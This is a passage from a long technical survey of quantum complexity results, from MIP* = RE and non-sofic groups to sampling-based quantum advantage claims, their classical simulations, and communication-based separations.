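MIP* = RE shows that the usual model and the commuting model differ for some game. Searching through larger and larger entangled states gives lower bounds that converge to the players' best chance of winning in the usual model. In 2008 Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín published a sequence of semidefinite programs that gives upper bounds converging to the best chance in the commuting model. If the two models always agreed, a computer could run both calculations side by side until the bounds showed whether the best chance of winning was 1 or at most 1/2. MIP* = RE implies that it could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

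Ji and colleagues describe such a game explicitly. Players in the commuting model can win it with certainty, but players in the usual model win at most half the time. In principle, an experiment using this game could show which model describes nature. Ji and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that 10^20 possible questions and answers would be enough. Lin considers that far too many for an experiment. Lin also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given game separates the models.

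Lin also showed that two-prover proofs in the commuting model can verify exactly the problems in coRE, those whose "no" answers an algorithm can eventually confirm. A verifier in this model could therefore check that a program runs forever, but not that it halts.

Alain Connes had raised a related question in 1976 while studying von Neumann algebras. These are collections of possibly infinite matrices, and the ones Connes considered have a trace, which works like an average of the entries on the diagonal. He suggested that finite matrices can always approximate such algebras as closely as one likes, keeping sums, products and traces nearly the same. Around 2011 Tobias Fritz, and independently Marius Junge and his co-authors, proved that if he was right, Tsirelson's two models would be equivalent. The models are not equivalent, so his conjecture is false.

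The proof gives a game that players in the commuting model can win with certainty, but it does not describe the winning strategy needed to build an algebra that violates the conjecture. Isaac Goldbring and Bradd Hart later used mathematical logic to show that the conjecture's falsity follows from the undecidability of game values, without using Tsirelson's problem.

### Infinite graphs and groups

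Mathematicians had asked similar questions about whether finite objects can approximate infinite ones. In 2007 David Aldous and Russell Lyons asked whether finite graphs can approximate every infinite random graph that looks statistically the same from each of its vertices. A finite graph approximates an infinite one if small neighbourhoods of a random vertex look nearly the same in both.

In 2024 Lewis Bowen, Michael Chapman, Alexander Lubotzky and Vidick showed that Aldous and Lyons's conjecture is false. They restricted the games to a special type and changed the definition of a strategy so that players permute a finite set instead of measuring qubits. If the conjecture were true, an algorithm could estimate the value of every such game. They then adapted the compression argument to show that these games, too, encode the halting problem.

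The corresponding question for groups, whether all of them are sofic, remained open until 2026. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite fragment of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy (Rényi Institute, 2026). In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced the first known group that is not sofic, found by an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra.

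This result uses a 2019 theorem by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom about groups with property (T), a strong form of rigidity. It did not come from quantum games, which many had considered the more promising approach, according to Thom's *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026). *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) explains that if certain groups with property (T) are sofic, then every finite fragment of the multiplication table of a third, associated group must appear exactly in the table of some finite group. OpenAI's model chose the groups so that the third is Thompson's group V, for which this is impossible. V is infinite, but a finite list of rules defines it completely, so a finite group that reproduced enough of its table would be a simplified copy of V, and the only finite simplified copy of V is the trivial group.

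In its first announcement, OpenAI said there had been "no progress" on these problems for at least a decade. It changed the wording after Thom objected that the proof depended on his and Kun's work.

This result has been examined more closely than the other one discussed here. The model also produced a Lean proof, and Thom, who knows the methods well, explained the idea publicly within days. Others have since built on the result. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* replaces OpenAI's groups with different ones, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) finds one with negatively curved geometry, and *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) constructs non-sofic groups whose proper subgroups are all sofic. A non-sofic group might still satisfy Connes's conjecture, because being sofic may be a stronger condition than the one Connes proposed.

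### Playing many games at once

OpenAI's other result concerns parallel repetition, the step in the compression procedure that restores the gap. The verifier plays n independent copies of a game at once and accepts only if the players win every copy. Because players can link their answers across copies, their chance of winning all n can be higher than the nth power of their chance of winning one.

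In an example due to Uriel Feige, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. Both must name the same player and correctly state the bit that player received. Without entanglement they can win with probability at most 1/2, because one of them always has to guess. When they play two copies together, both can name Alice in the first copy and Bob in the second. Alice answers both copies with the bit she received in the first, and Bob answers both with the bit he received in the second. They win both copies if these two bits are equal and lose both otherwise, so their chance of winning both is 1/2 instead of 1/4.

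Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that, without entanglement, the chance of winning every copy still shrinks exponentially as the number of copies, n, grows. He considered the players' chance of winning one copy given that they had won some of the others. If that chance were too high, two players could recreate the same situation in a single game, each using only their own question, and win more often than is possible.

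This is harder for entangled players, as Jain (2026) shows in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* with a state based on the CHSH game. Two qubits have amplitude 1/√2 on 00 and 1/√2 on 11, but the second amplitude becomes negative when both questions are 1. Each player's qubit looks completely random whatever the other's question is, so the measure of dependence that works classically is zero. Yet if the players could prepare this state from their own questions alone, they could win the CHSH game every time by applying Hadamard gates and then measuring. Jain instead uses a measure that detects the sign.

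In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning every copy shrinks for all entangled games, but only polynomially. Exponential decay was known just for special types of game, including the type that the original proof of MIP* = RE uses. OpenAI's model proved it for every two-player game. Suppose the best chance in one copy is 1 − ε, and let L be the number of bits needed to write down both answers. The chance of winning n copies is then at most about

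e^(−cε¹³n/L),

where c is a constant. Fang Song soon improved the exponent from 13 to 3, and Jain gave a different proof of the improved bound. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of copies needed from about 10^13 × L to about 1,000 × L. Jain also bounds the chance of winning most of the copies, which matters for real devices, since they lose some rounds through noise.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written a day or so after the announcement, Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed. He had not yet understood the proof, and complained that the write-up introduced its central idea deep in the paper without explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found in October that the Lean code for another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes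 equations, did not match the accompanying paper. Jain's proof is stronger reassurance about parallel repetition than the reported Lean version, because it reaches a better bound by a different argument that specialists can read.

### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

Interactive proofs also have a practical use in checking a quantum computer's answers. Anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but there may be no such check for a prediction of how a complicated material behaves, and a classical computer cannot repeat the calculation.

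Self-testing offers one solution. In 2013 Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Vazirani showed how a user with only a classical computer can direct two entangled quantum computers and detect any deviation by mixing the steps of the computation with many rounds of the CHSH game. A group in China demonstrated the approach in 2017 by having two small photonic devices factor 15. The method doesn't rely on unproved conjectures about hard problems, but the user must be sure that the two machines can't communicate.

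In 2018 Urmila Mahadev, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, found a method that needs only one quantum computer. Instead of physical separation, it relies on the assumption that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve the learning with errors problem, which asks for the solution of a large system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The security of ML-KEM depends on a more structured version of the same problem.

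Her method starts from Kitaev's history state, adapted so that the user can check the energy by measuring single qubits, either directly or after a Hadamard gate. The user has no quantum hardware, so the quantum computer has to do the measuring without knowing which kind of measurement the user wants:

1. For each qubit, the user sends a function f that takes a bit b and a string x. If the user wants a direct measurement, all outputs of f are different. If the user wants a Hadamard gate first, each output comes from exactly two inputs, (0, x₀) and (1, x₁). Only someone with a secret key can tell the two kinds of function apart.
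2. The quantum computer evaluates f in superposition, using the qubit as b. It measures the output y and sends it to the user. With the second kind of function, a qubit that had amplitudes α and β now has amplitude α on (0, x₀) and β on (1, x₁).
3. The user tosses a coin to choose between a test and a measurement. For a test, the quantum computer must return an input that gives y. For a measurement, it applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit of b and x and reports what it measures.

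For a direct measurement, the user ignores the report and uses the key to work out b from y. For a Hadamard measurement, the report consists of a bit c and a string d. The user computes x₀ and x₁ from y and flips c if d has a 1 in an odd number of the positions where x₀ and x₁ differ. The quantum computer can't find both x₀ and x₁ without solving the learning with errors problem, so it can't choose c and d to produce a false result.

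Users with some quantum hardware can do without this assumption. Sun and Vidick give a protocol in which the user first shares entangled qubits with the prover, and all later messages are classical. For any problem in QMA, the user reads only a fixed number of bits from the prover's messages, however large the problem is. But the user must also run a polynomial-size quantum computation on the qubits they kept.

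Experimenters have run a simpler relative of Mahadev's method that only tests whether a device is quantum. The test, from a 2018 paper by Mahadev and four co-authors, uses the same type of function with paired inputs. In a 2023 paper, Christopher Monroe and his colleagues reported running it and a related test on a trapped-ion computer. The machine had to measure some ions and wait for the next question without disturbing the others, so the team moved the two groups apart. The results exceeded what a classical device could achieve if the cryptographic problem were hard, but the problems used were small enough for an ordinary computer to solve immediately. One version relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For a 1,024-bit number, the quantum computer would need about a thousand nearly error-free qubits just to hold the superposition of inputs.

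## Hardness arguments for sampling experiments

Mahadev's method lets an ordinary user check a quantum computer, but running it securely takes far more nearly error-free qubits than anyone has built. Around 2010, theorists began to look for the least demanding task that would still separate quantum devices from classical ones, and settled on sampling. The device runs a circuit many times and outputs the bit strings it measures, and a classical competitor must output strings with the same probabilities. The main theorems about this task are conditional and still stand, but one conjecture behind the experiments has partly failed, and several estimates of classical running time were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

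### Boson sampling, IQP and random circuits

A device can be too weak to run every algorithm in BQP and still generate samples that a classical computer probably can't produce. In 2011 Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed boson sampling, in which identical photons pass through a network of beam splitters, and detectors record where they leave. The photons don't interact, so the device needs no two-qubit gates. The amplitude of each result is the permanent of a matrix that describes part of the network. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, which is the determinant with its minus sign changed to a plus.

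If one photon enters each side of a balanced beam splitter, the rows of the matrix are (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). The permanent is −½ + ½ = 0, so the photons never leave on different sides. Physicists first observed this effect in 1987. Determinants of large matrices are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that permanents are #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for computing them could be used to solve every problem in #P quickly.

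In 2010 Michael Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Dan Shepherd studied a restricted type of circuit called IQP. Maslov, Bravyi and colleagues (2024) describe its three stages in *Fast classical simulation of Harvard/QuEra IQP circuits*. The first and last stages apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit, and the middle one changes only the signs or phases of amplitudes. For n qubits, the amplitude of the all-zero output is then the average of all 2^n signs or phases. If the middle stage gives a minus sign to three of the eight 3-bit strings, this amplitude is (5 − 3)/8 = ¼. Anyone who could calculate such amplitudes could count the solutions of any Boolean formula.

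Random circuit sampling uses gates chosen at random from those a particular chip performs well. Hangleiter (2026) explains in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that devices were too small and noisy for algorithms like Shor's, so researchers looked for the smallest and most noise-tolerant computation with a large quantum advantage. He calls random circuit sampling nearly useless as a task.

### The collapse argument

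Bremner, Jozsa and Shepherd supposed that a classical program could sample exactly from the output of any IQP circuit in polynomial time. They then derived a consequence that few theorists believe:

1. The imaginary power of postselection would turn IQP circuits into full quantum computers. All they lack is a Hadamard gate in the middle of the circuit. To supply one, the circuit flips the sign of every amplitude in which both the old qubit and a fresh one are 1. It keeps only the runs in which the old qubit gives 0 after its last Hadamard gate. The fresh qubit then holds the old qubit's state with a Hadamard gate applied.
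2. Quantum computers with postselection solve exactly the problems in PP, so IQP circuits with postselection do too.
3. The classical program has the same output probabilities as the circuit. It therefore also has the same probabilities among the runs that postselection keeps, and with postselection it would solve every problem in PP.
4. Postselected classical computation lies inside the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The chance of acceptance among the surviving runs is a ratio of two counts of coin-toss sequences, and that level can estimate such counts closely enough.
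5. Seinosuke Toda had proved that a polynomial-time computer with an oracle for PP can solve every problem in the hierarchy. The whole hierarchy would therefore collapse to its third level.

The argument also covers samplers that get every probability right to within a factor smaller than √2. Real devices don't meet even this condition. If a certain string should never appear and a noisy device outputs it once in a billion runs, the probability is wrong by an infinite factor.

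### Allowing for errors

Aaronson and Arkhipov based their version of the argument on counting, which makes it easier to allow for errors. A classical sampler is an ordinary program that receives a list of coin tosses, so the probability of an output x is the fraction of lists that lead to x. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed how to use an NP oracle to estimate such a fraction to within a few per cent. His algorithm checks whether any list both leads to x and satisfies k random parity conditions. Each condition roughly halves the number of lists that qualify, so if the answer changes from "yes" to "no" at around k = 40, about 2^40 lists lead to x.

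Stockmeyer's method doesn't work on a quantum device, which has no list of coin tosses to count. The device's probabilities come from positive and negative terms that may almost cancel, and estimating them even to within a few per cent is #P-hard in the worst case. If a classical program matched the device exactly, Stockmeyer's method could make these estimates, and the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse.

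Now suppose that the sampler is slightly wrong. The usual measure of its error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the errors in all the output probabilities. If this distance is 0.005, the errors add up to 0.01 and average 0.01/2^n per string, so at least 90% of strings have an error of at most 0.1/2^n. The sampler could still have its largest errors on the string whose probability the proof needs. To prevent this, the proof uses a random circuit and a random string, so that the sampler's input doesn't reveal which string that is.

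An error of 0.1/2^n is small relative to a string's probability only if that probability isn't much smaller than 1/2^n. The proof therefore requires anticoncentration, meaning that a fixed fraction of the strings have probabilities of at least some fixed multiple of 1/2^n. In large random circuits, the probabilities usually follow an exponential distribution, in which about 61% of strings have a probability of at least 0.5/2^n. The sampler's error is then at most 20% of the string's probability for at least 51% of strings.

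An approximate sampler would give rough estimates for about half of all random instances. The polynomial hierarchy collapses only if such estimates are #P-hard for typical instances as well as for specially built ones, and nobody has proved that they are hard for typical instances.

### What theorists have proved

Bremner, Ashley Montanaro and Shepherd proved anticoncentration for random IQP circuits. Alexander Dalzell, Nicholas Hunter-Jones and Fernando Brandão proved it for random circuits on a ring of n qubits, where a number of layers proportional to log n is enough. Aaronson and Arkhipov had to assume it for boson sampling.

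Theorists have proved average-case hardness only for estimates far more precise than those a noisy sampler provides. Adam Bouland, Bill Fefferman, Chinmay Nirkhe and Vazirani gave the first such proof for random circuits in 2018. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique for circuits in which M gates are rotations by adjustable angles.

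Martiel and colleagues start with a circuit whose output probability is #P-hard to compute and add 1 − θ times a random angle to each rotation. At θ = 1 this is the original circuit, and at θ = 0 all its angles are uniformly random. For small θ the circuit is still almost typical, because the distribution of its angles differs from the uniform one by at most an amount proportional to θ. The output probability is very nearly a polynomial in θ. A program that handled typical circuits could therefore calculate the probability for many small values of θ, and fitting a polynomial to the results would give the value at θ = 1. They conclude that exact calculation is #P-hard even if the program succeeds on only 8/9 of the instances.

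Small errors ruin this method because the fitted polynomial has to be extrapolated far beyond the data. If a polynomial of degree 10 has small errors between 0 and 0.1, the error at 1 can be 3 × 10^15 times as large. For a circuit with 53 qubits and 430 two-qubit gates, the collapse argument requires that estimating output probabilities be hard even when errors of about 10^−16 are allowed. The proofs available in 2021 showed hardness only for errors of roughly 10^−1,100, ignoring constants.

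Bouland, Fefferman, Ishaun Datta and Felipe Hernández have since come much closer. For boson sampling with n photons, the argument needs hardness for errors of e^(−n log n − n), up to a polynomial factor. They proved hardness for errors smaller by a factor of about e^(n^δ), for any δ > 0, which still grows faster than any polynomial. They obtained a similar result for random circuits.

This gap may matter in practice. In 2019 John Napp and colleagues described a family of shallow random circuits that are hard to simulate almost exactly, under standard assumptions, but easy to simulate approximately in nearly all cases. So a hardness proof that covers only tiny errors can hold for circuits that offer no practical advantage.

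### The cross-entropy score

Experimenters also need evidence that their device is doing the computation. For random circuits they use the linear cross-entropy score, or XEB. They calculate the ideal probability of each string the device produced, take the average, multiply by 2^n and subtract 1. Suppose that the ideal probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05:

| Source of the strings | Average ideal probability | XEB |
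|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.25 | 0 |
| Perfect device | 0.365 | 0.46 |
| Perfect device in 10% of runs, coin tosses in the rest | 0.2615 | 0.046 |
| A program that always outputs 00 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a large random circuit, a perfect device scores about 1. If errors make the output uniformly random, the score is roughly the fraction of runs without an error. The last row shows that a program can outscore a perfect device without sampling from the right distribution. Repeating one string is easy to notice, but subtler cheats aren't.

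Estimating the score to within about 0.001 takes only a million samples, but it also requires calculating the ideal probabilities. For the hardest circuits, that calculation is as infeasible as the task itself. Experimenters therefore extrapolate from smaller or simplified circuits, and Hangleiter describes the result as a proxy of a proxy for how accurate the quantum state was.

### XQUATH and spoofing

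Even a correct XEB score is evidence of quantum advantage only if classical programs can't achieve it. The collapse argument doesn't show this, because it is about the whole distribution. In 2019 Aaronson and Sam Gunn proposed a conjecture called XQUATH to fill the gap. Always guessing that the all-zero string has probability 2^−n gives a mean squared error of about 2^−2n over random circuits. Under XQUATH, no polynomial-time classical algorithm can lower this error by even a constant times 2^−3n. For 53 qubits, that would be an improvement of one part in 10^16.

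Aaronson and Gunn showed that if XQUATH holds, no efficient classical program can reliably score noticeably above 0. The proof uses the fact that a high-scoring program's strings are more likely than average, so one can raise the guess of a given string's probability whenever the program outputs that string. The threshold has to be so low because the program outputs a given string with a probability of only about 2^−n.

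In 2021 Xun Gao and colleagues found a way to score well on XEB without simulating the whole circuit. They divided the qubits into groups, left out the gates that connect the groups, and simulated each group separately. This works because the groups' scores roughly add up, whereas fidelity, the overlap between the actual state and the intended one, multiplies. If two groups each have a score and a fidelity of 0.01, their combined score is about 0.02 but their combined fidelity is 0.0001. On one graphics processor, their program took two seconds to reach 2% to 12% of the scores of existing experiments.

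Errors in any gate lower a quantum device's score, but the classical program loses accuracy only at the gates it leaves out. To isolate a small group of qubits, it must leave out a number of gates proportional to the circuit's depth, so the remaining correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. If the depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits, n, the correlation still exceeds the 2^−n that XQUATH allows. XQUATH is therefore false for such circuits, though it could still hold for deeper ones.

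Dorit Aharonov, Gao and three colleagues announced a broader result in 2022. Their algorithm rewrites the computation as a sum over paths that give each qubit one of four labels at each step: no change, bit flip, sign flip or both. Noise shrinks a path's contribution by a fixed factor for every label other than "no change". With 1% noise, a path with 20 such labels keeps 82% of its contribution, while one with 2,000 keeps about two billionths. The algorithm adds up only the paths with few such labels. It takes polynomial time to sample from the noisy output of random circuits with anticoncentration, as long as the error rate stays fixed as the circuits grow.

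The degree of this polynomial rises as the error rate falls, and at existing error rates it is too high for the algorithm to be practical. The theorem still rules out a superpolynomial advantage from making random circuits larger at a fixed error rate, if the only goal is a small total variation distance from the noisy distribution. Experiments of a given size may still be too hard to simulate classically. Hangleiter argues on these grounds that quantum advantage has been achieved, though loopholes in scalability and verification remain open. When he informally asked other researchers, fewer than half agreed.

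### Google's 2019 experiment and its successors

Google's 2019 processor had 53 qubits and ran random circuits with 20 cycles of gates. The two-qubit gates failed about 0.6% of the time and the measurements about 4%, so only about one run in 500 was free of errors, which gave a score of about 0.002. Google collected its samples in 200 seconds and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

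In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out that this estimate referred to one algorithm and was not a lower bound. IBM researchers soon estimated that the task would take two and a half days. Other groups then cut the actual time to days on a small cluster of graphics processors, then to hours and minutes, and eventually produced better samples in less time than Google's device. The low score helped them because a million samples with a score of 0.002 are no better than 2,000 correct samples mixed with 998,000 random strings.

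None of this contradicted the hardness theorems, which describe how difficulty grows but don't establish how hard the problem is at 53 qubits. According to Hangleiter, the 2019 experiment is the only random circuit experiment that anyone has matched classically. Kechedzhi and Morvan (2024), in *Validating random circuit sampling as a benchmark for measuring quantum progress*, report circuits with twice the volume at the same fidelity. The company Quantinuum has used 98 trapped ions with lower error rates.

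The structured alternatives have been easier for classical computers to simulate. Hangleiter writes that researchers have simulated every boson sampling experiment except one recent one. Maslov and colleagues calculate an output amplitude of an IQP circuit run by Harvard and the company QuEra in less than three milliseconds.

New claims still depend on estimates of classical running time. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected a million samples from 61 qubits in 19 seconds, with a score of 0.0023. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a century. Like Google's figure, this estimate assumes particular classical methods.

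### The July 2026 experiment

On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced an experiment designed to measure its own accuracy. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents it as an answer to the reliance on proxies. The University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate 'quantum advantage,' outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* reports that the machine ran 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. The qubits were "logical" in the sense that 27 more qubits helped to detect errors, which the machine didn't correct. The team discarded every run in which a check failed.

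The design starts from a Clifford circuit, which uses only the gates that Gottesman and Knill showed how to simulate. Its final state has 2^n measurements, called stabilizers, that would each always give +1 on a perfect device. The average of their actual results equals the fidelity, which can be estimated from a random selection of stabilizers. The team later replaced the circuit with one on 64 qubits, for which Martiel and colleagues measured 80 stabilizers with 250,000 runs each. About 96 runs per stabilizer passed the checks, and these gave a fidelity of 0.38.

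The team then makes the circuit hard to simulate by adding T gates, which rotate the phase of the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a full circle. A T gate is a weighted sum of doing nothing and applying Z, the gate that flips the sign of that amplitude. So T gates placed where the checks can't detect a stray Z leave all the check results unchanged, and the checks still catch the same errors. The added gates can lower the fidelity only by making some previously harmless errors harmful, a loss of about 0.01 in simulations. Martiel and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the fidelity is at least 0.349.

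This certificate doesn't require anyone to simulate the hard circuit, and it allows noise that varies between qubits and over time. It assumes that errors behave like random flips, and the team randomizes the gates to make this more likely. It also assumes that T gates add no noise, which is plausible because the control software carries them out by shifting the phase of later pulses. When the team put Clifford gates in the same 314 positions, the fidelity was still 0.38. The figure of 0.349 also depends on the statistical errors following a bell curve. Without that assumption, the weakest limit on the measured fidelities is only 0.11. Unlike Mahadev's method, the certificate gives no protection against a dishonest operator.

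The evidence that the task is hard has the usual gaps. Martiel and colleagues prove that an exact classical sampler for the whole family of circuits would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, but they rely on conjectures for typical circuits and approximate sampling. Their average-case theorem applies to circuits whose rotation angles are all random, whereas the experiment uses a single fixed angle, and only where the checks allow it.

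### Classical replies

The first reply came about two weeks later. The original 70 qubits formed a line with 70 layers of gates, and the obvious simulation goes through the layers in order, storing up to 2^70 amplitudes. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) goes along the line of qubits instead. Only 35 gates connect each qubit to the next, and each contributes one two-valued variable, so 2^35 numbers are enough. The T gates act on single qubits, so they do not increase this number.

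Manabe and colleagues used 256 graphics processors to calculate the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37 minutes. From these probabilities they estimated a fidelity of 0.35, which supports IBM's certified minimum of 0.284 for that circuit. But their calculation also contradicted the claim that the circuit was beyond the reach of classical computers. They didn't produce samples of their own, but estimated that producing samples of the same quality would take about 11 minutes.

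The experimenters then joined the ends of the line to make a ring of 64 qubits with 73 layers and 314 T gates. A calculation that goes round a ring has to keep track of two boundaries at once, which puts Manabe and colleagues' method out of reach. In November 2026 Qiu and colleagues nevertheless sampled from this circuit on eight graphics processors:

| 64-qubit ring | IBM's quantum computer | Eight graphics processors |
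|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Certified fidelity | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |
| XEB | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

Qiu and colleagues replaced each T gate with an extra qubit, which gave a Clifford state on 378 qubits, and then summed over the extra qubits one at a time. For each sample, they chose the first 44 output bits uniformly at random, calculated the amplitudes of all 2^20 possible endings and drew one with the correct probability. Choosing the first 44 bits this way is approximately correct because the circuit spreads its output evenly. To certify the fidelity, they recalculated 64 samples, chosen before the run, at higher precision.

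They also sampled from an earlier 70-qubit circuit that had no T gates but was meant to be hard to simulate because of its final measurements. The experimenters had estimated classical running times of up to 10^25 seconds, but the same eight processors took 21 minutes. The two halves of the state are maximally entangled, so methods that rely on low entanglement fail. But this also means that 35 of the 70 output bits are fair coin tosses, and once these are fixed, 2^35 amplitudes describe the rest.

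The checks made the 64-qubit circuit tractable to simulate. Each check involves more of the circuit the further back it is traced, so the checks detect nearly all errors in the early layers and leave almost nowhere to put a T gate. Of the 314 T gates, 278 are in the last ten layers and only one is in the first 50. Late T gates add little to the difficulty of simulation. When Qiu and colleagues moved 36 of them to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks, the largest table in the best calculation they found grew from 2^39 to 2^54 entries.

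Within a week of this result, the experimenters posted another 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The best method Qiu and colleagues found for it needs a table of 2^61 entries, or about 18 million terabytes, far more than they could handle. The new circuit has seven checks instead of twelve, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples to the idea that better checks always make a circuit easier to simulate, so some design may still combine many early T gates with a high certified fidelity.

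## Experiments whose quantum advantage is proved outright

Classical programs can outperform a sampling experiment because nobody has proved how much time a classical computer needs for the task. Theorists can prove limits on other resources, such as how many bits one person must send another or how many samples an algorithm needs. Two recent experiments rely on such limits, so a better classical algorithm cannot overturn their results.

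### Hidden matching

In one-way communication, Alice and Bob each hold part of the input. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then answer. Only the length of the message counts, so both may compute for as long as they like.

The simplest problem with an exponential gap is hidden matching, which Bar-Yossef, Jayram and Kerenidis introduced in 2004. Alice has a string of N bits. Bob has a matching, which divides the N positions into N/2 pairs. He must name any one of his pairs and say whether Alice's two bits at those positions are equal. Alice doesn't know which positions he has paired.

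A message of log₂ N qubits is enough. Alice gives each position an amplitude of equal size, with a minus sign wherever her bit is 1. For the string 0110, the amplitudes are ½, −½, −½ and ½. Suppose Bob has paired position 1 with 2 and position 3 with 4. He measures which pair the state is in, but not which position. If he gets the first pair, the remaining amplitudes are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and a Hadamard gate reveals that the signs differ, so the two bits are different.

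Without qubits, Alice and Bob can agree in advance on k random positions, and Alice sends her bits at those positions. The positions form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is on Bob's list with probability 1/(N − 1). By the birthday effect, k must be around √N for Bob to expect a pair he can use. For about a million positions (N = 2^20), Alice must send roughly 1,450 bits to give him one such pair on average, compared with 20 qubits.

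No cleverer classical message does much better, as *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (2009) explains. A message of m bits has 2^m possible values, so a typical message is consistent with about 2^(N−m) possible strings for Alice. *Exponential separations for one-way quantum communication complexity, with applications to cryptography* applies Fourier analysis to a yes-or-no version of the problem. Roughly speaking, knowing only that Alice's string belongs to a set this large settles the comparison for at most about m² pairs. Bob's list contains about one in N of all possible pairs, so m² must be at least about N. This argument only counts messages, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about which computations are hard.

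By a theorem of Alexander Holevo, Bob can extract at most 20 bits from Alice's 20 qubits, even though she prepared them from a million bits, and his measurement uses up the message. The advantage comes from his freedom to choose the measurement after the message has arrived. It disappears if Bob may speak first, as *Exponential quantum communication reductions from generalizations of the Boolean Hidden Matching problem* (2020) points out, because he can name a pair. The advantage also depends on comparing bits in pairs. According to *Characterizing Quantum Advantage for Generalizations of the Boolean Hidden Matching Problem* (2026), Shi, Wu and Yu proved that with groups of k ≥ 3 bits, even a quantum message must have on the order of N^(1−2/k) qubits. For groups of three among a million positions, that is about 100 qubits.

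### Twelve qubits instead of at least 62 bits

Sending qubits between two accurate quantum computers is still difficult, so Aaronson, Harry Buhrman and William Kretschmer proposed using one computer at two different times. The computer prepares Alice's state, stores it, and later performs Bob's measurement, so a lower bound on the size of the message becomes a lower bound on the amount of memory.

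Hidden matching is too weak for such a test on existing hardware. Even without noise, the proven classical minimum exceeds the number of qubits only when there are at least nine qubits. *Experimental demonstration of quantum advantage for one-way communication complexity* (Kumar, Kerenidis and Diamanti, 2018) reports a version run with light. The experiment beat the best known classical protocol but not the proven minimum, and its number of optical modes grew exponentially with the number of qubits it imitated.

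A team from the University of Texas at Austin and Quantinuum therefore designed a task with a larger gap. In Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025), *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, Alice receives a description of a random n-qubit state and Bob receives a random Clifford measurement. Bob must output a string that this measurement would probably give on Alice's state. The team scores the strings by XEB, which is 0 for guessing and about 1 for a perfect device, and averages the scores over many rounds with new states and measurements.

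In a classical protocol, each possible message gives Bob a fixed rule for turning measurements into strings. Over random states, any single rule scores 0 on average, and its chance of scoring well is exponentially small in 2^n. With an m-bit message, Alice can pick the best of 2^m rules for her state, but this helps only if m is exponentially large in n. To reach an average score of ε, she must send a number of bits that grows roughly as ε²2^n, or slightly more slowly when ε is large.

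The team ran 10,000 rounds on 12 qubits of Quantinuum's H1-1 trapped-ion computer. The average score was 0.427, with a standard error of 0.013. The published range of 62 to 382 bits allows for five standard errors in each direction:

| Score | Classical bits provably needed | Classical bits known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.362 (five standard errors below) | 62 | |
| 0.427 (measured) | 78 | 330 |
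| 0.492 (five standard errors above) | | 382 |

The best classical program therefore needs at least 62 bits and at most 382, but nobody knows exactly how many.

The theorem is about classical protocols, so applying it to the experiment requires some assumptions about the device. The states and measurements must be truly random, so the team used a hardware source of randomness. The computer must also have no access to Bob's measurement choice while it prepares Alice's state. In the experiment, however, the random bits for that choice were already stored in control electronics a few metres from the ions. Kretschmer and colleagues compare this to loopholes in early Bell tests (experiments like the CHSH game), which later experiments closed. A sceptic could also argue that the ions stored information outside the 12 qubits, for example in other energy levels or in their surroundings.

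A larger gap would make that last objection less plausible. With 26 qubits, a classical protocol would need at least 1.1 million bits to score close to 1. But describing the circuit that prepares Alice's state would then also take at least 1.1 million bits, because otherwise she could send Bob the description instead of the state. The resources needed to prepare the state therefore have to grow exponentially along with the advantage. Even at 12 qubits, the team had to train a circuit with 86 layers of two-qubit gates to approximate each random state. They estimated an average fidelity of 0.464 for these circuits, compared with less than 0.004 for a standard exact method on the same hardware.

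### Complement sampling

The other experiment limits how many samples the player receives. A referee secretly chooses a set S containing half of all n-bit strings and gives the player a random member of S. The player must return a string that is not in S.

Suppose n = 3 and S contains 000, 001, 110 and 111. A classical player who receives 001 can rule out only that string. Four of the seven other strings are outside S, so a guess wins with probability 4/7. As n grows, this probability quickly approaches 1/2.

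A quantum player receives one copy of the equal superposition of all members of S. In the example, those four strings have amplitude ½ and the others have amplitude 0, so the average amplitude is ¼. The player applies the reflection about the average from Grover's algorithm. This turns each ½ into 0 and each 0 into ½, so a measurement always gives a string outside S.

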